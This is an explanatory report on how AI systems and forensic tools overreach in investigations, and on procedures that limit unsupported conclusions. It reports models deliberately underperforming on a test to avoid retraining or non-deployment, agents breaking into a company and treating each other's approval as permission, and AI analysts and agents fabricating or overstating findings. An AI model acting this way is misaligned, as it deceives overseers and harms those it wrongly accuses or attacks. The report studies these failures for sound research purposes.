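Singh and colleagues were less cautious about OpenAI's o3. In their scenario, a model takes an arithmetic test after reading in documentation that if it scores above 50%, the developers will not deploy it and will train it to forget arithmetic. Both o3 and R1 sometimes answered badly on purpose. They might have been trying to avoid those consequences, or taken the warning as a hint that the user wanted a low score.

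The researchers tested two ways to clarify the user's wishes without telling the model to do its best. In one version, they deleted a sentence about seeing whether the model could be deployed, lengthened the documentation, and marked the warning as for developers only. In the other, they moved the warning into a log of past edits, with a note that the policy still applied but that models should no longer see it. With either change, o3 stopped sandbagging. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions fully explained the behavior of both models.

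A co-author of an earlier study of o3 objected publicly that this went too far. That study found that o3 sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or abilities, but not when a high score led to an updated spreadsheet or a change in regulation. A model that was merely confused about what the user wanted should have underperformed in those cases too.

One author replied that confusion could produce the same pattern, because the prompt had mentioned deployment and only a warning about deployment would have contradicted it. The author asked for a test that kept the different consequences but removed deployment from the prompt. The critic already had data from such a test. Without the deployment sentence, o3's accuracy was still 10.6 percentage points lower under one short prompt and 9.9 points lower under another. The harmless consequences still produced no significant drop.

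The author agreed that these results answered the objection, called the original conclusion an oversight, and said the team had not investigated o3 rigorously. But the author defended the two changes as deliberate tests of confusion. The team had developed them on R1 and tried them on o3 without further adjustment, so it had not searched for a change that would make o3 look innocent. The critic was still unconvinced and argued that almost any misbehavior will disappear under some set of changes.

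The critic has the better case on o3. A change that stops a behavior shows that something in the original situation mattered, but not that the model had been confused. The "developers only" label might have worked as an instruction to ignore the warning, as the authors acknowledged. The critic claimed only that avoiding the consequences explained at least part of o3's behavior. The additional data support that claim but don't show how large the part was.

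The authors remained confident that R1 had been confused, partly because they could read its full chain of thought, which OpenAI does not provide for o3. They agreed that it was worth trying the test of different consequences on R1 too. The list of innocent explanations in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* includes R1's sandbagging but not o3's. Clearing a model is also a definite finding and needs as much support as an accusation.

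### Errors that AI investigators share

Agreement among several investigators is less reassuring if they are all likely to make the same mistake. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to AI agents that study whether a new model is safe. They imagine ten papers by such agents, each with some evidence that the model is not secretly pursuing its own aims. The danger looks small if the papers are treated as independent, but they may all be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave.

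Suppose that ten papers each assess a model, and that each would always clear a safe model and would clear a dangerous one half the time. If the papers are independent, a dangerous model would pass all ten only once in 1,024 times, so ten favorable papers have a likelihood ratio of 1,024 in favor of safety. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers share a false assumption that would make all of them clear any model. A dangerous model would then pass all ten about 10% of the time, and the ratio would fall to about 10. Another hundred papers based on the same assumption would hardly change it.

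Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors might be shared because copies of an agent have the same training, different agents may use the same methods and assumptions, and the people who review their work have biases in common. They expect AI agents to share more errors than human researchers do, and to produce more work than anyone can check carefully. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but it fits the finding that GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which come from different companies, usually made the same unsupported guess about the banking records.

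Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) faced a related problem in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examined how a group of OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. They worked at OpenAI for six days and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they relied on AI analysts. According to Greenblatt, these analysts were about as capable as the agents they were investigating.

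Semafor reported that one AI analyst did not clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had "approval from the board." The board was an unauthorized message board where the agents were planning the attack. The second analyst made the finding worse by treating the agents' approval of one another as permission.

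*How good are slop-vestigators?* tested 12 models on logs from another incident, in which OpenAI agents had coordinated through a wiki. The researchers compared each model's report with 38 findings from a human investigation. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on average, at 51.5%, although an older model took over partway through some of its runs. OpenAI's models were much less likely than the others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. This held when the researchers replaced OpenAI's name with Anthropic's throughout the logs, so loyalty to OpenAI is an unlikely explanation.

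A team of only OpenAI models, whatever its size, would probably omit that possibility. The omission may also reflect caution. The researchers thought that the logs did not clearly point to OpenAI, but their scoring gave credit for raising the possibility. A model that declined to name a source because the evidence was too weak would have lost the same points as one that never considered OpenAI.

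## Failures seen in actual use

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation whose organizers used the company's model Claude to break into computer networks. Claude sometimes gave them made-up login credentials, and sometimes told them it had extracted secret information that was actually public. According to the full report, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". The company considers such errors an obstacle to attacks without human supervision.

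When Claude describes a public document as secret, the mistake is harder to catch than a made-up password, which fails the first time somebody tries it. The document is real, so the operators would notice the mistake only if they found the document elsewhere. "Frequently" and "occasionally" are not rates, but they are consistent with Qian's finding that models extracting names from threat reports seldom invented a name but often misjudged what a real one meant.

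*Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police received a false murder tip from an Anthropic agent in July 2026. Police say the tip came from an automated test on randomly selected websites, so the agent fabricated it rather than misreading evidence.

### Vulnerability reports to curl

The curl project has a much longer record of AI-written claims, and its developers check each one. curl is a free program for transferring data over networks, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Anyone who thinks they have found a security flaw can report it to a small team led by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. The reporter usually claims both that the code behaves in a certain way and that an attacker could use this behavior to harm somebody.

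From 2019, the curl project offered rewards for reports of real flaws, eventually ranging from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Reporters risked little by being wrong, and AI tools made reports almost effortless to write. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report of an alleged new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a program for inspecting other programs as they run. But the supposedly flawed function did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

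Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, found that about 5% of the security reports sent to the curl project in the first half of 2025 described real vulnerabilities, down from more than 15% in earlier years. He classed about 20% of the reports as "AI slop", so most of the wrong reports were not obviously the work of AI. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of those reporters too, but he also thought that people were exaggerating their findings more than before. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

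By then curl had also received good reports from people using AI. In August 2025 a Google team working with an AI agent called Big Sleep reported a real vulnerability. Stenberg knew of no earlier one that AI seemed to have helped find. The next month the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, mostly found with an AI code analyzer called ZeroPath. The developers fixed about 50. They judged many of the others too minor to fix, and few were completely wrong.

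In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities had returned to 15 or 16%, although nearly every report now involved AI. It is hard to say why, because the rewards had ended, the models had improved, and security researchers had learned to use them, all within a few months.

The errors that remained were mostly overstatements. In May 2026 Stenberg received a scan of curl by Anthropic's model Mythos that listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and three were shortcomings already described in curl's documentation. According to the scan's notes, every finding had been checked a second time against the source code. Such a check can establish what the code does,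 but whether that behavior is a vulnerability also depends on what programmers should expect from the documentation.

A later scan with another Anthropic tool, OSS Scanner, showed the same weakness on a larger scale. Of the 45 findings it labelled as vulnerabilities, Stenberg reported that five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were just bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. About nine in ten findings were real defects, but only one in nine was a vulnerability. Stenberg says that human reporters also have trouble telling bugs from vulnerabilities, and that he has hardly ever seen anyone understate a problem.

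If curl's developers had ignored every AI-assisted report, they would have missed one of its worst flaws in years, which Anthropic's OSS Scanner tool helped find. In September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that a malicious server could make curl use memory it had already released, and could in rare conditions run its own code on the victim's machine. The report included a packaged environment for reproducing the fault. According to Stenberg, the developers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

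Better reports did not reduce the developers' work. In 2026 curl began receiving more than one report a day, about twice the 2025 rate. At one report a day, with 15% confirmed, about 310 reports a year would not be vulnerabilities, compared with about 170 at half that volume with 5% confirmed. The number of wrong claims had risen even though their proportion had fallen. Many of the newer ones did at least point to a bug. The developers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, which Stenberg called possibly their best decision in a long while. In October they made reports of less serious flaws public, partly so that outsiders could help assess them.

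### Cybercheck, an older automated tool

Police in the United States were using an automated system called Cybercheck before language-model agents could run investigations. Its maker, the Canadian company Global Intelligence, claims that its more than 700 algorithms can place a person at a specific location and time. The company says they do this by using public data to find wireless networks that the person's "cyber profile" has interacted with. According to a *WIRED* article in the AI Incident Database, the company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the process is fully automatic. An investigator enters the details of a case, and the system produces a report that names a suspect and a location.

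In 2021, sheriff's deputies in Midland County, Texas, asked for Cybercheck's help investigating the murder of a woman whose body was found in a roadside field. According to the resulting report, a suspect's cyber profile had contacted a wireless printer near the scene on the day she was found, a finding given with "97.25 percent accuracy". Even if a device did contact the printer, that wouldn't show that the suspect owned the device and was carrying it. The percentage doesn't help much either, because a jury couldn't calculate a likelihood ratio without knowing how often Cybercheck places innocent people near a crime scene.

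Outsiders had trouble checking the system's results. Mosher testified that a skilled investigator could reach the same results from public sources, but those sources don't normally show which devices have joined a particular wireless network. He also did not explain to defense lawyers how the system worked out a location from its data.

The challenges came mainly from the defense. The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool* describes a murder case in Akron, Ohio, where a forensics company reviewing the evidence found two Cybercheck reports that were identical except for their dates. If those were the dates when the suspect was supposedly at the scene, the date apparently had no effect on the rest of the report. In another Akron case, about a fatal robbery, defense lawyers demanded the program's code and accused Mosher of lying under oath about his expertise and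 about where and when Cybercheck had been used. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a company executive declined to comment, citing ongoing court proceedings.

In another murder case in the same county, prosecutors dropped the Cybercheck evidence two days before a hearing on whether Mosher's testimony was reliable enough for trial, so the system was never tested at the hearing. The defendant later pleaded guilty, but neither the plea nor the withdrawal shows whether the location report was right. Existing rules already allowed a challenge to the reliability of Mosher's testimony, without the proposed Rule 707, because he appeared as an expert witness. Prosecutors also withdrew Cybercheck reports in three other cases, according to court records and Donald Malarcik, one of the defense lawyers.

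### Arrests after false facial-recognition matches

Police facial-recognition software is also older than today's AI agents. It compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, every face returned belongs to someone else. The software may still have ranked the faces correctly by similarity, but an investigator makes a mistake by concluding that the top candidate committed the crime.

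Police were looking for a man accused of trying to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran surveillance images through its software, which returned what Biometric Update calls a 93% match with Robert Dillon, 51. Such a figure normally measures how similar two images are, not the probability that they show the same person, and in a large database several people may score about as high. About two months later, a witness picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup, according to the advocacy group Right on Crime. Police arrested Dillon nine months after the incident.

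ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) announces Dillon's suit against three law enforcement agencies. Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived hundreds of miles from Jacksonville Beach, says he had never been there. Prosecutors filed no charges and said they would have the arrest erased from his record. The announcement also alleges that police concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime, which, if true, goes beyond trusting the software too much.

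The witness's apparent confirmation was not independent of the face match. The ACLU of Minnesota explains that software selects a face because it resembles the culprit, so an innocent person chosen this way will probably look more like the culprit than the other people in the lineup. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 70% of the time. In a lineup of six, a witness choosing at random would pick an innocent suspect one time in six, so an identification would have a likelihood ratio of about 4. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom witnesses pick half the time, the ratio falls to 1.4. A detective who treats the lineup as separate confirmation in effect counts the resemblance twice.

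Some of the standard advice has this weakness. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), published by a company that sells face-recognition software, calls a match only a lead and recommends confirming it with independent evidence, such as an alibi check or a witness. An alibi check usually doesn't depend on what the person looks like, but a witness who chooses among photographs is relying on appearance, as the software did.

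Other people have described similar arrests:

| Person arrested | Alleged crime | The person's connection to the place | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randal Reid, Georgia, 2022 | Stealing purses in Louisiana | Had never been to the state | Six days in jail; $200,000 settlement |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee | A crime in North Dakota | Had never been to the state | More than five months in jail |
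| Robert Dillon, Florida | Luring a child in Jacksonville Beach | Had never been to the city | No charges; lawsuit pending |

Biometric Update reports that the match was the only basis for identifying Reid as a suspect. CaraComp reports that a woman is seeking $10 million from the police in Fargo, North Dakota, over her arrest after a false match, and that the police deny wrongdoing. In a similar dispute in Britain, Gould (2026) writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that Thames Valley Police requested Choudhury's arrest because of an alleged match and another force carried it out. Gould, who is the claimant's lawyer and therefore not a neutral source, also argues that the software is much more likely to misidentify people of Choudhury's age and skin color.

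The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office was also involved in a second case. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes the arrest of a 38-year-old man, called "Nick" in the article. The arrest cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. A judge ordered the record of the case expunged, but a police report remained. Payne links the arrest to faulty use of the software and a lack of investigative rigor. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, similarly criticizes police for treating possible matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate.

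This criticism is fair, but some tools are also at fault. In Baltimore, an AI camera system wrongly flagged a student as carrying a gun, according to the OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* (2026). The system's output was false before anyone acted on it. Cybercheck named a suspect and a place, which goes further than listing similar faces. A company that sells conclusions like these bears more responsibility for overreach than one whose software returns candidates and labels them as leads.

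### The missing denominator

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That is enough to show that such arrests happen, but not how often a match leads to one. If N is the number of arrests that followed a match, e the share that were wrong and d the share of wrong arrests that became public, then

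known cases = N × e × d

Suppose 12 wrongful arrests are known. If police made 1,000 arrests using the software and every mistake became public, the error rate was 1.2%. If they made 100,000 and every mistake became public, it was 0.012%. If they made 100,000 but only one mistake in 100 became public, it was 1.2% again. The number of known cases can also rise because police use the software more or journalists pay more attention, even if the software and the police are as accurate as before.

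The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Reid, Lipps and Dillon could all say that they had never been to the scene of the crime. A false match with someone who lived nearby and had no alibi would be much harder to disprove. That person might plead guilty or go to prison, and the case would look like a success for the software. Mistakes that lead to an arrest attract lawyers and reporters, while a company that blames the wrong employee for a data leak may settle the matter privately.

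Usage counts alone also can't give an error rate. Mosher testified in 2022 that Cybercheck had run about 1,900 searches since January 2021, but calculating how often it was wrong would require knowing where the people it searched for really were. Benchmarks and black-box studies include the right answers, but researchers choose the cases.

curl comes closer than the other examples to providing an error rate from actual use. Its developers judge every report they accept for review, and they want to publish the invalid ones as well as the valid ones, so outsiders can count both and examine the reasoning. The figure of 15 or 16% still covers only what people chose to submit. It leaves out findings that a careful researcher checked and discarded, and vulnerabilities that the AI tools missed. It also depends on the security team's own judgment of what counts as a vulnerability, which reporters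 sometimes dispute.

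## Procedures that limit unsupported conclusions

*Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* describes cognitive bias as subconscious, so examiners cannot prevent it by trying harder. Instructions also have limited effect on AI models, as the cautious prompt in the medical-exam experiments showed. Laboratories and developers have therefore changed the procedures investigators work under.

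### Revealing the case in a fixed order

To reduce the risk of bias, linear sequential unmasking sets the order in which an examiner sees information (NIST, *Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU)*). *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposed it for forensic decisions generally. A fingerprint examiner who follows it studies the crime-scene print and writes down its details before looking at the suspect's print. *Biased and Biasing* extends the idea to detectives and prosecutors, recommending that they watch camera footage before reading witness statements.

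After the Mayfield fingerprint error, and partly because of the inspector general's findings, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach, in which examiners record the details of the crime-scene print before they see the suspect's. A reviewer can then see which details the examiner noticed only afterwards.

Most of the evidence concerns the harm that the procedure should prevent. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Some of those changes were probably due to the ordinary inconsistency that the 2012 retest measured. The experiment also can't show how much accuracy a laboratory gains by withholding such information from examiners.

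Working laboratories have published little that would settle this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica* describes a pilot in which that country's forensic laboratory handled disputed documents using the fixed order, staff training and blind proficiency tests. The department, which supported the pilot, gives no error rates, and even with them it would be hard to tell which of the three changes had helped. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers a worksheet because laboratories had received little concrete guidance on using an expanded version of the method.

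Some practitioners doubt that controls on cognitive bias are worth the trouble. *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science* reports a risk assessment at Forensic Science SA, a laboratory in South Australia. The assessment favored simple, cheap measures that do not reduce efficiency, and found limited benefit in some others. In an abstract published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS, 2018), DNA practitioners argue that controls on bias have to fit a working laboratory's constraints and its need for communication, and suggest a strong technical review as an alternative.

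A fingerprint examiner can describe a print without knowing anything about the case, but a digital examiner searching a disk with a million files has to know what to look for. One solution is for a colleague who knows the case to choose the searches and for an examiner who doesn't know it to interpret the results. This takes two people, and the examiner may miss the significance of an email that the colleague would have recognized.

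### Checking without knowing the first answer

*Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* explains that blind verification keeps one examiner's conclusion from influencing another's. Scurich and Albright found only one study of verification among firearms examiners, which used real cases in Europe. In that study, the odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when they did not know the first examiner's result. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second.

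Five times the odds can be a modest or a large change, depending on how often informed colleagues disagree. If they disagreed in 2% of cases, for example, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. Nobody knew the true answers in the cases studied, so some of the extra disagreements may have been new mistakes by the second examiner. The result is still evidence against relying on technical review, at least where the reviewer starts from the first examiner's conclusion. In the 2023 proficiency test on which many examiners did badly, one participant's false identification passed such a review when a colleague who already knew the participant's conclusion agreed "without any further discussion".

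Blind verification costs a second full examination, and somebody also has to resolve the disagreements it produces.

### Known non-matches among the samples

Examiners usually receive one suspect's sample, often with a hint about the expected result. Scurich and Albright quote submission forms that read "Please match these bullets to this gun". *Cognitive bias affecting forensic expert opinion* lists the filler-control method as one remedy. It works like a police lineup. The examiner receives the suspect's sample along with several others that the laboratory knows do not match, and is not told which one is the suspect's.

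Suppose each case contains one suspect's print and four fillers. If the suspect is innocent and their print is no more similar to the culprit's than the fillers are, a false identification will land on a filler four times out of five. The laboratory sees those mistakes immediately and can use them to estimate the ones it cannot see. Eight false identifications of fillers in cases with innocent suspects imply about two false identifications of the suspects themselves. The estimate fails if the suspect came from a database search, because the search picks similar prints. The fillers would then have to be just as similar, and the examiner would have five comparisons to make instead of one.

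Hidden test cases apply the same principle to whole cases. Managers at Houston's laboratory have run them for years, although examiners sometimes recognize the tests.

### Fixed wording

Many laboratories also restrict which phrases can appear in a report. In a handwriting example from Forensic Science Simplified, the evidence "very strongly supports the proposition" that the writer of the known samples wrote the disputed text. This wording describes the strength of the evidence and leaves the probability of authorship to the court.

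Examiners who use the same terms may mean different things by them. Firearms examiners have a five-point scale of conclusions. According to Scurich and Albright, researchers who analyzed data from a well-known study found that examiners did not interpret the scale's categories consistently. One examiner in the 2023 test believed that a change to the laboratory's quality manual meant inconclusive results were no longer allowed, and so reported the nearest definite answer.

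### The same procedures for an agent

Developers can control what an AI agent sees more strictly than a laboratory manager can control what examiners hear from colleagues. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system that uses this control to diagnose software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles. The system turns the original complaint into a neutral incident record and gives that record to four agents, each working in its own session. One of the four looks for recent code changes that could have introduced the fault, and abstains unless it finds evidence of one. If the complaint named a suspected cause, a fifth agent evaluates it separately.

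| Procedure | Version for an agent | State of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Hide the suspected cause until the agent has recorded what the logs contain | *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* uses a similar design |
| Blind verification | Give a second agent the records and the question, but not the first answer | Indirect evidence only, from models that shared the same unsupported guess |
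| Known non-matches | Mix in logs from accounts or machines that had no part in the incident | Benchmarks include harmless cases; hidden ones in live work are untested |
| Fixed wording | Let the agent choose only from phrases with a stated minimum of evidence | Proposed but untested |

The second row needs the most caution, because GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made nearly the same guesses about the banking logs without seeing each other's answers.

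### Tying each finding to a record

*Holmes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an agent that investigates denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a machine with traffic. It does most of the work without its language model. Simple counters monitor the network, and the model starts only when traffic looks abnormal. Ordinary software then condenses a few representative packets into an Evidence Pack, which contains readable strings, counts of packet types and a measure of how random the contents look.

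The model may use only this pack. It fills in a fixed form, and every item of evidence must include a word-for-word quote from the pack. A program sends the form back if a field is missing or malformed, but the quotation rule is an instruction in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues list ten incidents from a 15-minute replay of recorded and simulated attacks. The agent named six correctly. Its confidence averaged 87% on those six and 92% on the four it got wrong. In one of the four, about 98% of the packets were bare acknowledgments, which indicates an ACK flood, but the agent reported with 95% confidence a SYN flood, which consists of connection requests. Two other errors were milder, because the agent recognized that the attacker was bouncing traffic off other people's servers but did not name the type of server. The prompt included an instruction to prefer "Unknown" when the structure of the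 traffic was unclear, but the agent never did so in these ten incidents.

The quotation rule makes such mistakes easy to find, since a network engineer can compare the 98% figure with the conclusion in seconds, but it doesn't prevent them. The evaluation also didn't include a version without the rule, so it can't show whether quoting made the model more accurate.

*GSAR* (2026) goes further by checking how each claim relates to its evidence. Each claim cites raw tool outputs, and a judging model sorts the claims into groups that include grounded, ungrounded and contradicted. The judge can also leave a report unscored. If it worked correctly, it would have marked the SYN flood claim as contradicted, but it is also a language model and can misread the packets too.

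Tests of such systems need a strict definition of "grounded". *DataTrace* (2026) uses a program to find the smallest set of observations that separates the true cause of a fault from every plausible decoy. An agent that names the right cause without covering this set has made a lucky guess. *DataTrace* acknowledges that "grounded" means only that the agent covered the required evidence, so an agent could count as grounded after opening every necessary record and ignoring them all.

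Other instructions in a prompt can weaken a rule that requires evidence. In *DiagChain* (2026), agents that reconstruct attacks may add a step only if it cites evidence they have observed. The same prompt requires them to include at least tentative steps once they have evidence, rather than leave the reconstruction empty. Labeling steps as tentative reduces the harm, but the instruction still gives agents a reason to describe an attack when their records don't fit one.

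Ordinary programs are the cheapest way to check these ties, and in the banking experiment a simple lookup made no mistakes. A program can confirm that a log line exists, that a quotation is exact and that a timestamp falls within the incident. It can also apply experts' rules, such as never accepting a ShimCache entry alone as proof that a program ran on Windows 10. But somebody has to write each rule and revise it when Microsoft changes the record it covers.

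### Writing the report from structured evidence

In Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, the language model does not investigate at all. Other software has already estimated how far an attack has progressed, selected the important events and chosen a response. DeepFaith turns those results into short text fields, and the model writes a report from them. A checking step then splits the report into separate claims, compares each with the fields and calculates

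F = supported claims / all claims

If F is below 0.8, the system writes the report again.

| Method | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| Language model without the structured fields | 32% |
| Fixed templates | 28% |
| Language model that reasons before writing | 25% |
| DeepFaith without the final check | 14% |
| DeepFaith | 8% |

The fields and the prompt accounted for most of the improvement, since the share was already down to 14% without the final check. The further drop to 8% means less than it seems to, because DeepFaith rejects drafts using the same score that the evaluation reports. The figure for templates is also odd because a template copies its contents directly from the evidence, so the claim matcher may have rejected some accurate statements. In a separate analysis of 200 reports, templates had a slightly lower rate of invented events than DeepFaith (5.2% against 6.1%), but they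 left out critical evidence at a rate of 22.5%.

With a threshold of 0.8, a 20-claim report can pass with four unsupported claims, and one of those could be the accusation. An investigator would do better to require support for every claim that names a person or a cause.

The score also measures agreement with the software that supplied the fields. In the paper's example, that software gives a 78% probability that the attacker is moving from one machine to another. If the estimate is wrong, a report that repeats it still gets full marks. DeepFaith therefore limits what the writing step can add, but it does not catch an overreaching conclusion made earlier.

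### Making rival explanations compete

JustDiag, another system from Peking University, addresses the earlier step. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, built it to find the causes of failures in data centers. A coordinating model proposes several explanations and breaks each into claims that the records could confirm or refute. Expert agents examine the records and mark each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. The system ranks the explanations by

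score(h) = Σ [ supports(c) − contradictions(c) ]

where the sum covers every claim c belonging to explanation h. This is close to analysis of competing hypotheses, except that supporting evidence also raises the score. Three claims that all depend on one faulty sensor can count three times.

Besides the score, JustDiag checks how many claims the agents have assessed, whether serious conflicts remain and whether it still lacks evidence that would separate the leading explanation from its rivals. It then labels the case resolved, provisionally resolved, stalled or in need of more evidence. In one stalled case, the system favored the explanation that an application was overloaded under a flood of connections, but it kept two alternatives and named a check that could separate them. A version without these procedures had declared the same case resolved and blamed a saturated disk.

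| 66 real incidents | Without the procedures | JustDiag |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the final diagnosis | 51.0 | 57.7 |
| Quality of the recorded reasoning | 44.0 | 50.5 |
| Cases completed | 65 | 62 |
| Average time | 316 seconds | 457 seconds |
| Text processed | 154,000 tokens | 218,000 tokens |

GPT-5.4 was the only judge of quality, and it scored the diagnoses by comparing them with accounts by the company's engineers. The procedures raised the score by 6.7 points but took about 45% more time. Bi and colleagues describe the extra unfinished cases as well-calibrated caution. Three cases are too few to establish that, and the scores don't show whether the evidence in those cases was insufficient.

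It is unclear whether competition between explanations helped. In a smaller test on ten incidents, removing it raised the diagnosis score slightly, from 53.6 to 55.8, and the system completed all ten cases instead of eight. Removing the links between findings and evidence lowered the reasoning score from 53.8 to 35.4 but the diagnosis score only to 49.1, so a reader who saw only the diagnoses might barely have noticed the decline in reasoning.

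Too much procedure can also keep an agent from reading the decisive record. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found that simple agents writing their own queries diagnosed faults better than agents with elaborate fixed steps. In one case, a shopping-cart service was producing errors because it could not reach the inventory service, and its logs showed this. One of the procedural systems followed steps that did not include reading the logs, and its built-in judge accepted the cart service as the cause in the first round. The real cause was the inventory service, which had produced no errors of its own.

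*CyberClear* (2026) divides the work among three agents. One reconstructs an attack from logs, another tries to reproduce its steps in a real environment, and a third checks the work. Reproduction can expose an impossible step, but a step that can be reproduced may still not be the one the attacker took.

### Letting evidence license the verb

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, June 2026) proposes that evidence should determine which verbs an AI system may use. A single positive test might permit "is consistent with", "supports" or "demonstrates under these conditions", but not necessarily "establishes" or "discovers". Under this proposal, the system may state a claim only if it has the kind and amount of evidence that the claim requires.

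Let W(C) be the claim C together with all its weaker versions, and L(E) the claims that evidence E permits. The reportable claim is then

C* = the strongest claim in W(C) ∩ L(E)

A writer can weaken a claim by using a milder verb, a narrower scope or a less ambitious explanation. In one of Li's examples from scientific research, evidence that selected drugs acted against leukemia cells in a laboratory supports a statement about those cells, but not the claim that an AI system discovered new treatments. Li also wants each report to state the stronger claim that the evidence does not support. The rule also limits claims in headlines and summaries, because a careful sentence under the title "Insider stole passwords" still leaves readers with an accusation.

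Li sets out levels for scientific claims, from a hypothesis to a practical application. An intrusion team could write its own levels for the question of whether a program ran:

| Permitted wording | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| "is consistent with the program having run" | A record that also appears when a program has not run, such as a ShimCache entry |
| "supports the conclusion that it ran" | One record that Windows normally makes only when a program runs |
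| "establishes that it ran" | Two such records, made by different parts of Windows, with no unexplained conflict |

Nobody has yet shown that the proposal reduces overreach. Each field must still decide how much evidence a verb requires, because the proposal's mathematics doesn't specify it. That is the hardest part, and firearms examiners have struggled to apply five categories consistently. A program could enforce the rows above more uniformly than people do. But "is consistent with" would still be a poor phrase for a jury, since evidence can be equally consistent with guilt and innocence.

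### What human reviewers can check

Most of these systems leave the final decision to a person. At the 2026 DFRWS digital forensics conference in the United States, Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) led a session on when practitioners can trust AI. They considered AI useful for generating leads, sorting documents and email, and helping with code, but said it should not drive judgments such as whether an image depicts a child. They called the examiner's duty to evaluate and validate results "non-delegable" and asked which principles of safe use could be enforced by software.

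Assigning someone to review an agent's work doesn't ensure that they have time to do it. Checking all 773 tool calls by the winning agent in the SANS contest would take about 64 hours at five minutes each. A reviewer can realistically check the records behind the main findings and rerun a few commands, but will find it much harder to notice a log that the agent never opened.

A model's visible reasoning might show a reviewer what to check. Michelet, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hey GPT-OSS, looks like you got it* with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that runs on an investigator's own computer and shows its full chain of thought. They ran it 60 times on four forensic tasks and could analyze 58 of the runs. It gave correct, well-justified answers when judging whether a chat was relevant to a case and when looking for an attack in a history of typed commands.

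The most revealing of the four tasks used a timeline from a suspected data theft. The model had to answer yes or no, although the timeline could not establish whether anyone had copied the file to a USB drive or whether the internet connection had been active. Its answer matched the suspicion in the prompt every time. Its reasoning often weighed both answers and noted the missing evidence, but the final answer omitted this doubt. Michelet and colleagues accepted the justification in only three of 14 runs, even though the reasoning for this task received the highest average score of the four.

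The reasoning was therefore useful for discovering hidden doubt, but across all the tasks the researchers found no clear relationship between the reasoning scores and the answer scores. More reasoning was not better either, since at the highest setting the model repeated itself and speculated about proxies and missing data. The researchers recommend treating the reasoning as supporting detail and advise against presenting it in court as the explanation for an answer. Human examiners have a similar limitation. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* points out that their accounts of how they reached a conclusion may not reflect how they actually reached it.

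The researchers scored the runs themselves, usually with one person per run, and did not compare investigators who could see the reasoning with others who could not. The study therefore shows that the doubt was visible in the reasoning, but does not show that a busy examiner would notice it. Allowing "cannot determine" as an answer would have been a simpler remedy. Text inside the evidence can also mislead a model, so human review of its report is not enough on its own.

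### One finding, from raw claim to report

Suppose an agent examines a Windows 11 company laptop and writes, "At 14:02 the accountant ran a password stealer and sent our passwords to the attackers." It cites a ShimCache entry, a Prefetch file, a Background Activity Moderator entry and a line in the firewall log. A program confirms that all four records exist and that the agent quoted them exactly, but the agent's sentence still contains several unsupported claims.

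| Raw claim | What the safeguards find | Wording that remains |
|---|---|---|
| "At 14:02" | A rule identifies 14:02 as the time the file last changed; the other two Windows records give 14:09 | "at 14:09" |
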